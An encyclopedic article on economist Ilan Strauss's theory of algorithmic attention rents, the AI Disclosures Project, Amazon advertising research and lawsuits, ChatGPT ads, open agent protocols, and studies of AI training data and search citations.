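# Ilan Strauss on AI Market Power, Disclosure and Algorithmic Rents

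## Ilan Strauss and the theory of algorithmic attention rents

Ilan Strauss is a South African economist who studies the market power of artificial intelligence (AI) companies and digital platforms, meaning services such as Google Search or Amazon's marketplace that match users with outside suppliers and advertisers. With the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London (UCL), Strauss argues that dominant platforms profit by steering their users towards worse results than they could show. He and O'Reilly expect AI companies to be tempted to do the same. They run the AI Disclosures Project, a research group that presses AI companies to report how they manage their systems and make money from them.

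Strauss worked in development economics before he studied digital platforms. According to his published CV, he completed a doctorate at the New School for Social Research in New York in 2020, after working for the African Development Bank and UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. His earlier papers deal with foreign investment in South Africa and slowing investment rates in developing economies. He joined UCL's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose in 2021 and headed its digital economy research from June 2022 to May 2024. The Omidyar Network, the eBay founder's philanthropic organisation, funded that work on "algorithmic rents".

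In July 2024 the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a research organisation in New York, launched the AI Disclosures Project, led by O'Reilly and Strauss. The SSRC said existing AI governance dealt with dangerous capabilities and malicious users but neglected the risk that companies would, for commercial reasons, cut corners to grow, exploit their market power once the market matured, or find a danger and spend too little on countering it. The founders planned to learn from companies that behave responsibly and turn their practices into "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", modelled on accounting standards. In Social Science Space's *New SSRC Project Aims to Develop AI Principles for Private Sector* (2024), O'Reilly complained that AI companies' disclosures were so haphazard that comparing one year with another was almost impossible. The Omidyar Network gave $250,000 and the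 Patrick J. McGovern Foundation $150,000; the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation was the third funder.

Strauss's post at the SSRC ended on 26 January 2026, and the AI Disclosures Project left the SSRC. The project is now at Code for Science & Society, a US nonprofit that the project's *Be a part of our mission* names as its fiscal sponsor. According to the nonprofit's *Privacy Policy* (2026), a sponsored project becomes part of the nonprofit, which takes on legal and financial responsibility for it. O'Reilly and Strauss remain co-directors, but the project's emphasis has shifted. Its *Open, Participatory, Governable AI Markets* is mostly about protocols, the shared technical standards that let different companies' software work together, and treats disclosure as one function of a good protocol.

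### Economic rent

O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato developed the theory behind this work at UCL in 2023, before the project began, and published it in 2024 as *Algorithmic Attention Rents* in the peer-reviewed journal *Data & Policy*. According to Cambridge University Press, in *Algorithmic rents*, the theory holds that as platforms grow, their algorithmic control over attention makes them better able to extract rents from users and suppliers.

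Economic rent is income above what a competitive market would pay, earned by controlling something scarce. O'Reilly (2024), in *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents*, gives the example of a patented drug. The patent's owner can charge a high price until the patent expires, when makers of generic versions enter the market and the price falls. The difference between the two prices shows the size of the rent.

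Economists have long disagreed about whether such income does harm. Adam Smith, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill wrote when landowners took much of the harvest that other people had grown, and they regarded rent as a lasting cause of inequality. Many twentieth-century economists saw it as an aberration that competition would remove. Joseph Schumpeter gave the best argument for tolerating it, which is that the prospect of earning unusual profits until others catch up gives companies a reason to invent.

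O'Reilly accepts Schumpeter's point and extends it into a life cycle. In the growth years of a technology, the leading companies take a large share of the profits, but they also create new value for users, suppliers and even competitors. He calls this income "rising tide" rent. Then growth slows. The share of US adults using the internet rose from about 60% in 2000 to nearly 80% in 2011, and was 83% in both 2013 and 2014. Investors still expected rising profits from companies that were running out of new users, and the companies began to take more from the users and suppliers they already had. O'Reilly calls this later income "robber baron" rent. Unlike an innovator's temporary profit, it comes from other people's dependence on the company rather than from new improvements in what the company offers.

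### From scarce attention to payment for visibility

The theory of algorithmic attention rents holds that the scarce resource search engines and marketplaces control is their users' attention. The idea goes back to a 1971 talk by Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He foresaw that people would need machines to help them cope. Google and Amazon built such machines. Their ranking algorithms picked a few web pages or products out of millions, and the companies prospered because the picks were good. An organic result is an item that the platform's algorithm selects as relevant, with no payment for its position.

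Simon observed that people with too many options to compare look only until they find one that is good enough. On a platform with a reliable ranking, that option is usually near the top, so users learn to start there and often look no further. This leads to position bias, in which users tend to click what is placed most prominently, whatever its quality. Trust in the platform strengthens the habit because a high position looks like a recommendation.

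A platform with trusting users can therefore change the top results and keep most of the clicks. When it shows results worse than the best it could show, users lose time, quality, or both. The authors call that loss an attention rent. The platform earns money from it only when suppliers who used to reach customers through a good organic ranking pay to regain the visibility they have lost. Those payments are the pecuniary rent. The authors call the whole process "algorithmic attention rents", from control of the ranking through the users' loss to the suppliers' payments.

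In *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024) argue that shoppers may not leave Amazon when its results get worse. Users rely on the algorithm precisely because they cannot survey the market themselves, and a person who never saw the better product has no reason to leave. The standard objection is that competition is "just a click away", so the practice cannot last because shoppers can easily go elsewhere. Strauss and his coauthors answer that this assumes well-informed users who notice the decline. Their argument leads them to an unusual definition of dominance, in which a platform is dominant when it can disregard much of what its ecosystem "knows" about quality and still make a profit.

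The same reasoning explains how a free service can exploit its users. Competition authorities often look for market power in high prices, but Google doesn't charge users for searches. Users give the platform their attention instead, and it can take more by making them scroll further for the same answer, or leave them with a poorer one. Users may also pay more for what they buy, when suppliers who pay for visibility add the expense to their prices.

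### An invented example

In a made-up example, shoppers make 1,000 searches for a kettle, and the top slot on the page draws 300 clicks whichever kettle fills it. The organic algorithm picks a $20 kettle as the best match. A rival sells an equally good kettle for $22 and offers the platform $1 a click for the slot. One in five clicks on the slot ends in a purchase, either kettle costs $12 to make, and the company without the slot gets none of these sales.

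| | $20 kettle on top, unpaid | $22 kettle on top, paid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the 60 buyers spend | $1,200 | $1,320 | $120 more |
| Profit of the $20 kettle's maker | $480 | $0 | $480 less |
| Profit of the rival | $0 | $300 | $300 more |
| Platform's advertising income | $0 | $300 | $300 more |

The platform and the rival together gain $600, and the buyers and the displaced maker lose $600, so selling the slot only transfers money and produces nothing. The attention rent includes the buyers' extra $120 and the time of anyone who scrolled on to find the cheaper kettle. The platform's $300 is the pecuniary rent.

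The maker of the displaced $20 kettle could buy its place back. At $1 a click, it would keep $180 of its former $480 profit, shoppers would again see the best match first, and the platform would still collect $300 for a position the kettle used to hold on merit. To recover its old profit on the same number of sales, the maker would have to charge $25. But it might not win the auction. It earns $8 a sale, so a click is worth at most $1.60 to it, while the rival's higher-priced kettle earns $10 a sale, which lets the rival bid up to $2.

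The theory depends largely on how readily people buy what they see first. If only one click in ten led to a sale, the rival would just break even at $1 a click and would have little reason to advertise. The theory holds only if users keep their trust when shown a worse result, which the authors tried to measure on Amazon.

The platform in the example does not need to know who the shoppers are. Here the authors differ from Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) attributes the power of technology companies to the personal data they gather to predict and influence behaviour. In O'Reilly's view, Google and Amazon came to serve users so well by drawing signals out of masses of data. The scarce thing they control is attention, and the abuse lies in how they direct it. This difference matters for regulation because a strict privacy law could stop a platform from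 tracking anyone and still leave the top slot for sale. Data remains relevant because platforms use it to decide which advertisement to place where. In *Kirill Chernovol on M. Mazzucato's book "Rent in the Digital Age"*, a review for the Gaidar Institute in Moscow of a book containing the theory, Chernovol (2026) objects that the authors leave out the value that user data may have as a commodity in its own right.

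### How to recognise a rent

The authors judge whether a result is "worse" by the platform's own standard, which is how its organic algorithm ranks products or pages by relevance. If the platform then directs users to something that algorithm placed lower, the deviation is evidence of a rent. Regulators therefore do not have to decide for themselves which result is best.

The most direct way to apply the test is to compare the rank, price and quality of paid and organic results. The authors also check whether an advertisement duplicates an organic result on the same page. If it does, the user sees less variety, and the supplier may be paying for a click it would have received for free. Position on the screen is another clue, because even an excellent organic result does little good several scrolls below where people look.

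All of these comparisons depend on the organic results still being good. A platform might let them get worse, either to save money or to make advertisements more attractive, and the gap between paid and organic results would then shrink even as the service got worse for users. So the authors propose comparing a dominant platform's organic results with those of competitors that depend more on keeping their users happy. This comparison is harder to interpret, because a smaller search engine may give worse answers simply for lack of resources. O'Reilly also points to advertising and seller fees that grow faster than a marketplace's sales. That pattern fits a pecuniary rent, though it would also appear if advertisers were finding the service more useful.

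### Objections

Chernovol's main objection is to "best" as a standard. He argues that it varies with the user and the task, and can shift from something measurable to a judgment about how things ought to be. A platform may also openly aim for a mix of quality and revenue. In that case, a gap between paid and organic results reflects the business model, and proving a rent would require showing that users didn't get what they expected and that quality had fallen, not merely changed.

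The organic ranking may not be neutral either. In *Digital Attention Intermediaries*, a survey that does not discuss the theory, the Mannheim economist Martin Peitz (2024) notes that Amazon's recommendations arguably favoured products it expected to be profitable even when it was only a retailer. He adds that this may also have served customers, at least in the long run. If an organic ranking already favours the company, a test that measures departures from it will underestimate exploitation.

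Strauss and his co-authors answer by pointing to what the platforms promised. Google said it would find the right page and send people on to it, Amazon calls itself the most customer-centric company on the planet, and users formed their habits based on those promises. This is a reasonable answer for product search, where price gives a common measure and few people would rather pay $22 than $20 for the same kettle. It works less well for a feed of videos or posts, where it is hard to tell worse results from merely different ones, and where the platform's own ranking may reward whatever keeps people scrolling.

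Advertising can also tell people something they want to know. Peitz points out that readers of fashion magazines seem to enjoy the advertisements, while audiences for television, radio and streaming mostly dislike them, so the effect has to be established case by case. Targeted advertising arguably makes it cheaper to launch a new product for a small group of buyers. This matters for the test because an algorithm that relies on past sales and reviews will rank a newcomer low however good it is. If the $22 kettle were new and better made, the paid slot might be the only way for shoppers to discover it. Charging for prominence is also an old practice. Shops have long charged manufacturers for the best shelves, and Peitz likens a poor listing to a dark corner at a trade fair. He does, however, consider it new that a few companies control access to so many activities at once.

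O'Reilly objects to advertisements that take the place of organic results, not to advertising as such. He writes that Google's advertisements once ran beside the organic results, in a different colour, as an additional stream of useful information. He concedes that the harm is smaller on Google than on Amazon because a very large share of Google searches carry no advertisements. The suggested remedies that Chernovol reports from the book follow the same distinction. They would reserve some of the most prominent positions for organic results, and show the organic result first when an advertisement only repeats it. These rules would leave room for the unknown kettle, but a regulator could not tell from them alone when a paid result that departs from the organic order has informed shoppers and when it has misled them. Someone would have to find out whether the people who clicked were satisfied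 with what they bought, and the platform holds most of that evidence.

High profits may also simply be the return on heavy investment. Economists use the term quasi-rent for the temporary reward that a better product or earlier spending brings. *Platform and Data Rents*, an overview of the dispute, presents the case for rent, which includes sharply higher markups at a few dominant firms, and the case for quasi-rent, but does not decide between them. Mazzucato and her co-authors acknowledge the difficulty. In the second part of the book, they separate useful rents from harmful ones and use patents to show how a temporary reward can become a long-lasting monopoly profit, a change that studies of innovation often miss.

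Their theory has one advantage here, which is that it does not infer exploitation from the level of profit. A company could earn a fortune from an excellent ranking and extract no attention rent, while a struggling one could extract a good deal. But a deviation from the organic order does not show how the platform spends the money. Some of it may pay for better search, faster delivery or a new line of business, and O'Reilly grants that the large platforms kept innovating, citing Amazon's cloud computing service. A full account would have to weigh those benefits against the losses of users and suppliers, but the test measures only the losses.

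O'Reilly also thinks that extraction eventually hurts the company that does it. He cites IBM's hold on mainframes and Microsoft's on the personal computer, and predicts that Amazon will lose customers "sooner or later" unless it cuts back. On that view, even robber baron rents are temporary. He does not estimate how long they last, and suppliers who depend on the platform have to pay in the meantime.

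## From Amazon search results to chatbots and AI agents

The theory of algorithmic attention rents depends on users continuing to click the top results after those results get worse. Strauss and his coauthors measured this on Amazon, but Strauss has only made a prediction about chatbots. For AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf, the AI Disclosures Project has proposed a way to keep the market open.

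### What shoppers click on Amazon

In *Behind the clicks* (2024), Rufus Rock, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato analysed the results of more than 2,000 product searches on Amazon. For the three most-clicked products in each search, they estimated how far price, quality and place on the screen explained the clicks, allowing for how prominent each position looked.

Among these popular products, the advertisements were on average 17% more expensive and one-third less relevant than their organic counterparts. Relevance and prominence both strongly predicted clicks. But shoppers were less sensitive to relevance and price in the five most prominent spots, four of which were typically advertisements. The working paper, Rock, Strauss and colleagues (2023), had reported the stronger result that neither significantly influenced shoppers in those spots. The weaker finding is still consistent with the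 theory, which only requires a platform to keep most of the clicks.

The data show what shoppers clicked but not why. Amazon puts products near the top partly because it expects people to want them, so some of the apparent effect of position may come from a familiar brand or fast delivery. A more expensive product may also be better. The price comparison covers only the three most-clicked products, so it leaves out advertisements that shoppers skipped. Some people who click on an advertisement for an expensive product also go back without buying it. To separate the effect of position from that of quality, researchers would have to move the same product up and down the page and measure its sales.

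Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, came closer to doing that. Yu, an economist then at Stanford, recorded Amazon's results for several thousand popular search terms six times a day over two months in 2022, and found from daily changes in products' organic rank that position affected sales. Yu also found that the top sponsored products cost 16% more than their organic counterparts, almost the same gap as in the clicks study.

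### Is competition one click away?

Strauss and his coauthors also had to show that such findings matter in law. Strauss (2024) quotes the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp for the "click away" objection in *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, a set of slides for a competition-law conference. Hovenkamp argues that people who bought dish detergent from a large site last month are not tied to that site today.

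Strauss replies that this view assumes an older kind of market. Economists such as George Stigler, in 1961, treated information as something buyers lacked and advertising as a way to supply it. On Amazon, where there is too much information, an advertisement above the organic results may hide a better match that the algorithm has already found. Strauss and colleagues conclude that antitrust's standard model cannot analyse this kind of power.

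Strauss also uses Hovenkamp's own treatise, written with Phillip Areeda, which includes in its definition of a product "the information that a competitive market would ordinarily provide". By that definition, a marketplace that makes its best matches hard to find supplies a worse product even if prices don't rise. A court would still need proof that Amazon can do this because it lacks strong rivals, a question Strauss raises in the slides but doesn't settle. He also doubts that more competition would fix many of the harms, and suggests consumer protection as another approach.

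In an experiment reported in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) hid Amazon's own brands from shoppers on its site. The shoppers switched to similar products and did not search harder or become more likely to shop at other retailers' sites. This fits Strauss's account of whether shoppers leave, but it is a mild test because close substitutes were still available.

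### Do shoppers lose overall?

People may also stay with Amazon because its algorithms benefit them. Lee and Musolff (2021), in *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search*, studied the Buy Box, the panel on a product page that recommends one of several sellers of the same item. They estimated that 26% of shoppers consider only the recommended seller; a later version, Lee and Musolff (2023), put the share at 34%. Amazon's algorithm strongly favours low prices, so sellers cut theirs, and shoppers gain an estimated $60.7 billion, but in the long run fewer sellers enter the market and the gain shrinks to $0.9 billion. The study concerns the choice of seller, not search advertising, but it shows that relying on a recommendation can benefit shoppers when the algorithm favours low prices.

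Some evidence also supports advertising. Columbia Business School (2025) describes a field experiment on an online marketplace in which sponsored listings benefited both shoppers and the retailer. The best argument for advertising is Yu's finding that it made less established products more visible on Amazon. Yu then built a model of shoppers, sellers and Amazon to estimate what would happen if organic results replaced every sponsored one.

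| Effect of removing advertisements | Amazon keeps its commission | Amazon resets its commission |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' surplus | up 12.6% | down 4.3% |
| Sellers' profits | up 14.1% | down 8.4% |

The results reverse because Amazon would respond to losing its advertising income by raising the commission it charges sellers by 4.7 percentage points. If the model is right, a ban on advertisements would change how Amazon collects money from sellers without reducing its power to charge them. Yu finds that shoppers and sellers would both do best with some advertisements, but fewer than Amazon shows, and suggests that policymakers consider a cap on them. A cap would work much like the reserved organic positions proposed in Mazzucato's book.

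The model estimates a product's worth from what people buy. This assumes that shoppers judge products accurately, but Strauss's central argument is that they often can't. Yu partly relaxed the assumption and got similar results. Still, if shoppers take a high position as a sign of quality, the model may overestimate the worth of products in paid positions.

Amazon also has its own reason to limit biased recommendations. Etro (2023), in *e-Commerce Platforms and Self-preferencing*, points out that sponsored results reduce the commissions a marketplace earns on organic sales, so it gains less from the bias. Etro discloses having consulted for Amazon in antitrust investigations.

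### The cases against Amazon

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, has made part of this argument in court. In September 2023, the FTC and a group of states sued Amazon, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly. Among other things, they said the company had replaced relevant organic results with paid ones and deliberately increased "junk ads". Judge John Chun let the case proceed in autumn 2024 but dismissed a few of the states' claims, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to the ABA Journal, Chun will decide whether Amazon is liable before he considers remedies. Amazon denies the charges and says its prices are competitive.

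The trial was due in October 2026. It is now set for 29 March 2027 in Seattle, without a jury, according to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*. The two sides answered each other's last big pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, and their replies are due on 23 December. The trial date could still move. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays in a California case must push the trial back.

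Those filings deal mainly with Amazon's pricing rules. The FTC says that Amazon denies sellers the Buy Box when it finds their products cheaper elsewhere, and that its rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust. Chun could therefore rule on the case without deciding whether ads made the search results worse.

A second lawsuit is about the advertisements themselves. On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states accused Amazon of secretly inflating prices in its advertising auctions for seven years (Picchi, *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon over alleged secret ad surcharge scheme*). They put the overcharge at more than $20 billion (Law360, *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*). If they prove this, it would show that Amazon could charge more for visibility without losing its advertisers, which would be good evidence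 of a pecuniary rent. It would not show an attention rent, since sellers can overpay for an advertisement that suits the shopper perfectly. The FTC (2026) brought this case over deceptive and unfair practices, which is closer to the consumer-protection route that Strauss suggested.

### Will chatbots get worse?

On the last slide of his 2024 talk, Strauss extended the argument to AI. Large language models such as ChatGPT were not yet profitable, he wrote, and "to make profits they will have to degrade quality". He gave no data for this. He might expect it because, under the theory, people who trust a chatbot stop checking its answers, and a company under pressure to earn money can exploit that trust. This may be easier with a chatbot than with a search page, because chatbot users often get a single answer and cannot see what the company left out.

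The writer Cory Doctorow uses "enshittification" for such a decline, in which a platform first serves its users and later exploits them. In *Big Tech's "attention rents"*, Doctorow (2023) had already connected that idea with the work of Strauss and his coauthors. The term covers a platform's whole decline, while the theory of attention rents describes one way of profiting from it and offers a way to measure the damage.

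OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December OpenAI's finance chief said ad revenue was running at $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so $3 billion a year is only $2.50 per user. Amazon, by comparison, took in $47 billion from advertising in 2023. OpenAI's ad business is still at an early stage, and most of the pressure to earn more from each user probably lies ahead.

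So far, OpenAI describes an advertising system that does not change ChatGPT's answers. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that a language model reads the conversation to work out what the user wants, and an auction helps decide which sponsored placement appears. This process runs separately from the one that writes the reply, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). If the separation holds, advertisers cannot pay to appear in the answer, and ChatGPT resembles the early Google that O'Reilly praises, which showed advertisements beside the organic results.

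Outsiders cannot easily check this. On Amazon, researchers can compare paid and organic results on the same page, but ChatGPT doesn't show a ranking behind its answers. Researchers could ask it the same shopping questions from accounts with and without advertisements and compare the recommendations. This test would still miss a decline that affected every account equally.

The commercial results are mixed. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, several days before OpenAI announced its first $1 billion rate in August, advertising agencies were complaining that the ads did not perform. Perhaps people trust ChatGPT's answers but not the ads next to them. That would be good for users, but it would also give OpenAI a reason to make the ads harder to ignore.

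Shopping features have also moved towards advertising. In 2026 Amazon put sponsored products into its shopping assistant, and OpenAI dropped a ChatGPT checkout feature that did not depend on advertisements, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings*. A fee on completed sales would have given OpenAI an incentive to recommend things people will actually buy, as Etro argues Amazon's commissions do for Amazon. Marketplace Pulse also reports that a high rank on Amazon's search page does not carry over into the assistant's answers, so researchers cannot simply use the search ranking as the organic benchmark for the assistant.

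Strauss's "have to" is too strong, because OpenAI has ways to make money without degrading its answers. OpenAI says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising helps pay for the free version of ChatGPT, and that it also earns money from subscriptions, business customers and developers. Subscribers can cancel if the answers get worse. Switching should also be easier than on Amazon, since anyone can put the same question to two chatbots and compare the replies, and a rival needs no warehouses or sellers. OpenAI may still choose to degrade its answers, but nothing it has disclosed about its advertisements shows that it has done so.

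These restraints protect free users least, because those users have no subscription to cancel. The restraints also weaken as a chatbot remembers more of a person's work and preferences, since anyone who leaves has to start again elsewhere. The AI Disclosures Project is trying to address this problem through its work on protocols.

### Agents and open protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, released by the AI company Anthropic in November 2024, for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. For example, someone might ask an agent to buy a kettle for under $25. A shop that supports the protocol runs a program called an MCP server, which gives the agent's application a list of tools, such as "search products" and "place order", with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The application passes the list to the language model, which picks a tool and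 fills in the inputs, here "kettle" and "$25". The application sends the request to the server, often after asking the user's permission, and the server runs the search and returns the results. The model then uses the results to choose its next step.

The economic benefit comes from sharing one standard. If ten AI applications each needed a custom link to each of 100 services, developers would build 1,000 links. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs one implementation, or 110 in all. A new assistant can then reach the same services as an established one.

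Isobel Moure, a researcher at the project, led the writing of its 2025 work on the subject, including "Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies" and "Protocols and Power", with O'Reilly and Strauss as coauthors. As summarised in the AI Disclosures Project's *Year One*, they argue that MCP can spread power more widely because it separates "context", meaning the user's data, from the application that holds it. For this to work, companies must offer open interfaces, so that other companies' software can reach their services, and memory must be portable, so that users can take it with them. Users could then move to a better assistant without losing years of accumulated preferences, so companies would have to keep earning their custom. Strauss has continued to write about open technology, including in "Open Source Ecosystems", published in May 2026 on the website of O'Reilly's company.

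This is an argument about how markets should work, and the authors have not measured whether MCP makes anyone more likely to switch. The protocol by itself meets neither condition. It specifies how applications send requests and how servers reply, but it does not require a shop to run a server or to answer a competitor's agent. A company can support the standard and still charge rivals for access, limit how many requests they make, or withhold its most useful data. The protocol also does not require a chatbot company to hand over the information it has stored about a user.

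A dominant company can also keep control of what surrounds an open standard. Google publishes Android's core code for anyone to use, but most phone makers outside China want Google's app store and accept its licence terms to get it. With agents, the company could control the list of tools. If ten shops offer tools for searching for kettles, the company that runs the assistant can decide which of them its users may connect to and which the model checks first. It could then sell the first position, as Amazon sells the top of its search page.

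Agents would make such a sale harder to notice. PPC Land reports that Amazon's assistant can already buy a product by itself when the price falls to a level the customer has set, and that the customer has 24 hours to cancel. Someone who also lets an agent choose the product may never see the alternatives. Position bias would matter less, because the person no longer clicks on anything, but the company would have even more control over the choice.

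In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block as a fund within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Shared ownership makes it harder for any one company to rewrite the standard to suit itself, but the foundation's backers include large AI companies that may share an interest in keeping newcomers out. The foundation also cannot make Amazon admit a rival's agent or make OpenAI release its stored memory of a user. Companies would have to agree to that, or governments would have to require it.

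## Three studies of what AI companies do not reveal

AI companies publish little about the text they train on, the web pages their search tools read, or the harm their products do. Between April and June 2025, the AI Disclosures Project released three studies that tried to establish some of this from outside the companies.

### Paywalled books in training data

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss asked whether OpenAI had trained its models on books that readers must pay for. They used membership inference, a method for estimating from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data.

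O'Reilly's own publishing company, O'Reilly Media, lent the researchers 34 books. The company puts the first 1,500 characters of every chapter, and all of chapters one and four, online as a free preview, so the researchers could compare free and paywalled text from the same book. They cut the books into 13,962 passages of about 120 words.

They then gave OpenAI's models a multiple-choice quiz called DE-COP. In each question, the model has to pick the book's exact wording from four versions of a passage. The other three are paraphrases that the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write. Models may favour an answer based on its position, so the researchers repeated each question with the answers in all 24 possible orders. Blind guessing would be right 25% of the time.

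A high score on the quiz is weak evidence by itself that a model trained on a book, because a capable model can often tell human prose from a machine's paraphrase without having seen either before. The researchers therefore used newer books as a baseline. A model cannot have trained on a book that came out after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If it picks the original more often for older books than for these newer ones, training on the older books is a likely reason.

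The AUROC score (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the quiz results separate the two groups. One way to calculate it is to pair each older book with each newer one and find the percentage of pairs in which the older book has the higher quiz score. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means that every older book scored higher than every newer one. The AUROC score does not measure the share of books that OpenAI used or the probability that it used them.

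| Model | Training cutoff | Paywalled text | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 54% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | 56% | 55% |

Rosenblat and his coauthors concluded that non-public text had become much more important in OpenAI's training data between the first model and the second. The Social Science Research Council presented that inference as a fact in the title of its announcement, *New Research Reveals OpenAI's Models Trained on Non-Public Copyrighted Content* (2025).

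The sample is too small for such confidence. The researchers left out books from the year of a model's cutoff, and according to the latest version of the paper, from 2026, the GPT-4o test used 24 books, of which only five came out after the cutoff. That makes 95 pairs of an older and a newer book, and a score of 82% means that the older book ranked above the newer one in about 78 of them. Each newer book appears in a fifth of the pairs, so one unusual book could move the score by as much as 20 points, which is more than the 18-point difference between paywalled and free text. Parts of two of the five newer books had been online earlier. If GPT-4o trained on those parts, the test would understate how well it recognized the older books.

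A model might also find an older technical book's wording easier to pick out without having seen the book, because thousands of websites discuss the tools it covers. A book from 2024 may describe software that a model with a 2023 cutoff barely knows. The researchers checked for this with GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff as GPT-4o. A difference that came purely from the books' dates should have appeared in both models, but Mini scored close to chance.

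This check is weaker than it looks. The researchers also suggest that Mini did badly because smaller models memorize less text, and a model too small to memorize the books may also be too small to detect changes in their language and subject matter. A better baseline would be passages written at the same time as the older books but never released.

The researchers had expected GPT-4o to recognise free text more readily than paywalled text, because free text is easier to collect and other sites often copy it. They suggest that the free previews may be more formulaic and so less memorable. With only five newer books, chance could also explain the result.

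Even if GPT-4o trained on the paywalled text, the quiz cannot show how OpenAI got it. All the books in the study were in LibGen, an online library of pirated books. Users may also have pasted passages into ChatGPT, and those conversations may have entered the training data. In the first version of the paper, Rosenblat and colleagues mention both routes but still write that GPT-4o's familiarity with the books "likely reflects a deliberate effort by OpenAI", although the quiz gives no evidence about intent.

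O'Reilly has a commercial interest in the result, since his company would gain if AI developers had to pay for books. The O'Reilly Foundation helped fund the study. In an article for O'Reilly Media, O'Reilly recalls proposing a "participatory content economy for AI" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who promised to get back to him and "never did". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the researchers have published their code, but it is a reason to want people with no stake in the result to repeat the study with another publisher's books.

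The 2026 version has a more cautious abstract, includes confidence intervals and discloses the conflict of interest. It does not list a journal, while the project's other two studies have appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

The method may also become less useful as models improve. The researchers say it works less well on small models, on more advanced ones and on models with certain kinds of later training. A model that could always tell human writing from a paraphrase would score 100% on every book, old or new, so its AUROC would be 50% whether or not the developer had used the books. A result near chance therefore doesn't prove that a company left the books out of its training data. The 82% is a good reason to ask OpenAI what it trained on, but only the company's own records could settle the question.

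### Web pages without credit

A chatbot with a search tool also reads new material while it answers. It sends a query to a search engine, retrieves some pages and writes a reply based on them, with or without links. If a publisher's page helped with the answer but received no link, the publisher gets no visitor and so earns nothing from advertising or subscriptions. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often this happens. They counted the relevant pages that a system had read, according to its search log, and subtracted the number it cited to get what they call the attribution gap.

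Their data came from a website where people put a question to two AI systems at once and vote for the better answer. *Search Arena* (Angelopoulos, Darrell and Norouzi, 2025) describes the full collection of more than 24,000 paired conversations. Strauss and his coauthors used about 7,000 questions from March and April 2025, which gave them 13,929 usable answers from 11 systems in three families. They counted a citation only if it appeared in the text of the answer and led to a page in the log, so they left out numbered references that pointed to nothing and links to pages outside the log.

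| | OpenAI GPT-4o | Google Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages read | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no page in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Expected uncited pages on a standard question | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |

The last row comes from a two-step statistical model that estimates how likely an answer is to leave at least one page uncited and, when it does, how many pages it leaves out. For Gemini, the probability was 70.3% and the number about 4.3, which multiply to roughly 3. For Sonar, the probability was 99.3% and the number about 3.1. These estimates are for a current-affairs question with five search results. Sonar usually reads ten pages, so it typically leaves more pages uncited than the estimate in the last row, with a median of five.

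OpenAI's figures look best but are the least reliable. The authors suspect that OpenAI trims its logs to list little except the pages its answers cite. About 7% of the citations in GPT-4o's answers led to pages missing from its logs, and in a few informal trials ChatGPT's own search screen showed far more visits. If the authors are right, the expected gap of 0.18 pages reflects how OpenAI keeps its logs and is almost no guide to how fairly it credits sources. In that case, a company can shrink its gap by disclosing less, and Perplexity looks bad partly because it lists what it reads. Logs can also overstate the gap if they include pages that contributed nothing to the answer.

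The 92% for Gemini should also be read with caution, because the study counted only citations in the text of the answers. Google sends developers who use Gemini's search tool a separate set of data that links each statement to its sources, and leaves them to turn it into clickable citations. A sample response in Google's documentation has no links in the answer's text. The study may therefore have scored some answers as uncited although Google had supplied the sources. It also tested the version of Gemini that Google provides to developers, not the consumer app, where Google itself decides what users see. The authors say the result undermines claims that Gemini will have a negligible effect on other sites' traffic, but they did not measure traffic.

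They also count answering without a search as a form of exploitation, since the system then relies on what it learned in training. This stretches the idea, because some questions need no search. The study's own category of games and creative writing had a high rate of answers without citations, at 40%. Answers given without a search also have an attribution gap of zero, so they score perfectly on the study's main measure. This matters a great deal for GPT-4o, which gave 1,309 answers without a citation. In all but 67 of them, the log listed no pages it could have cited.

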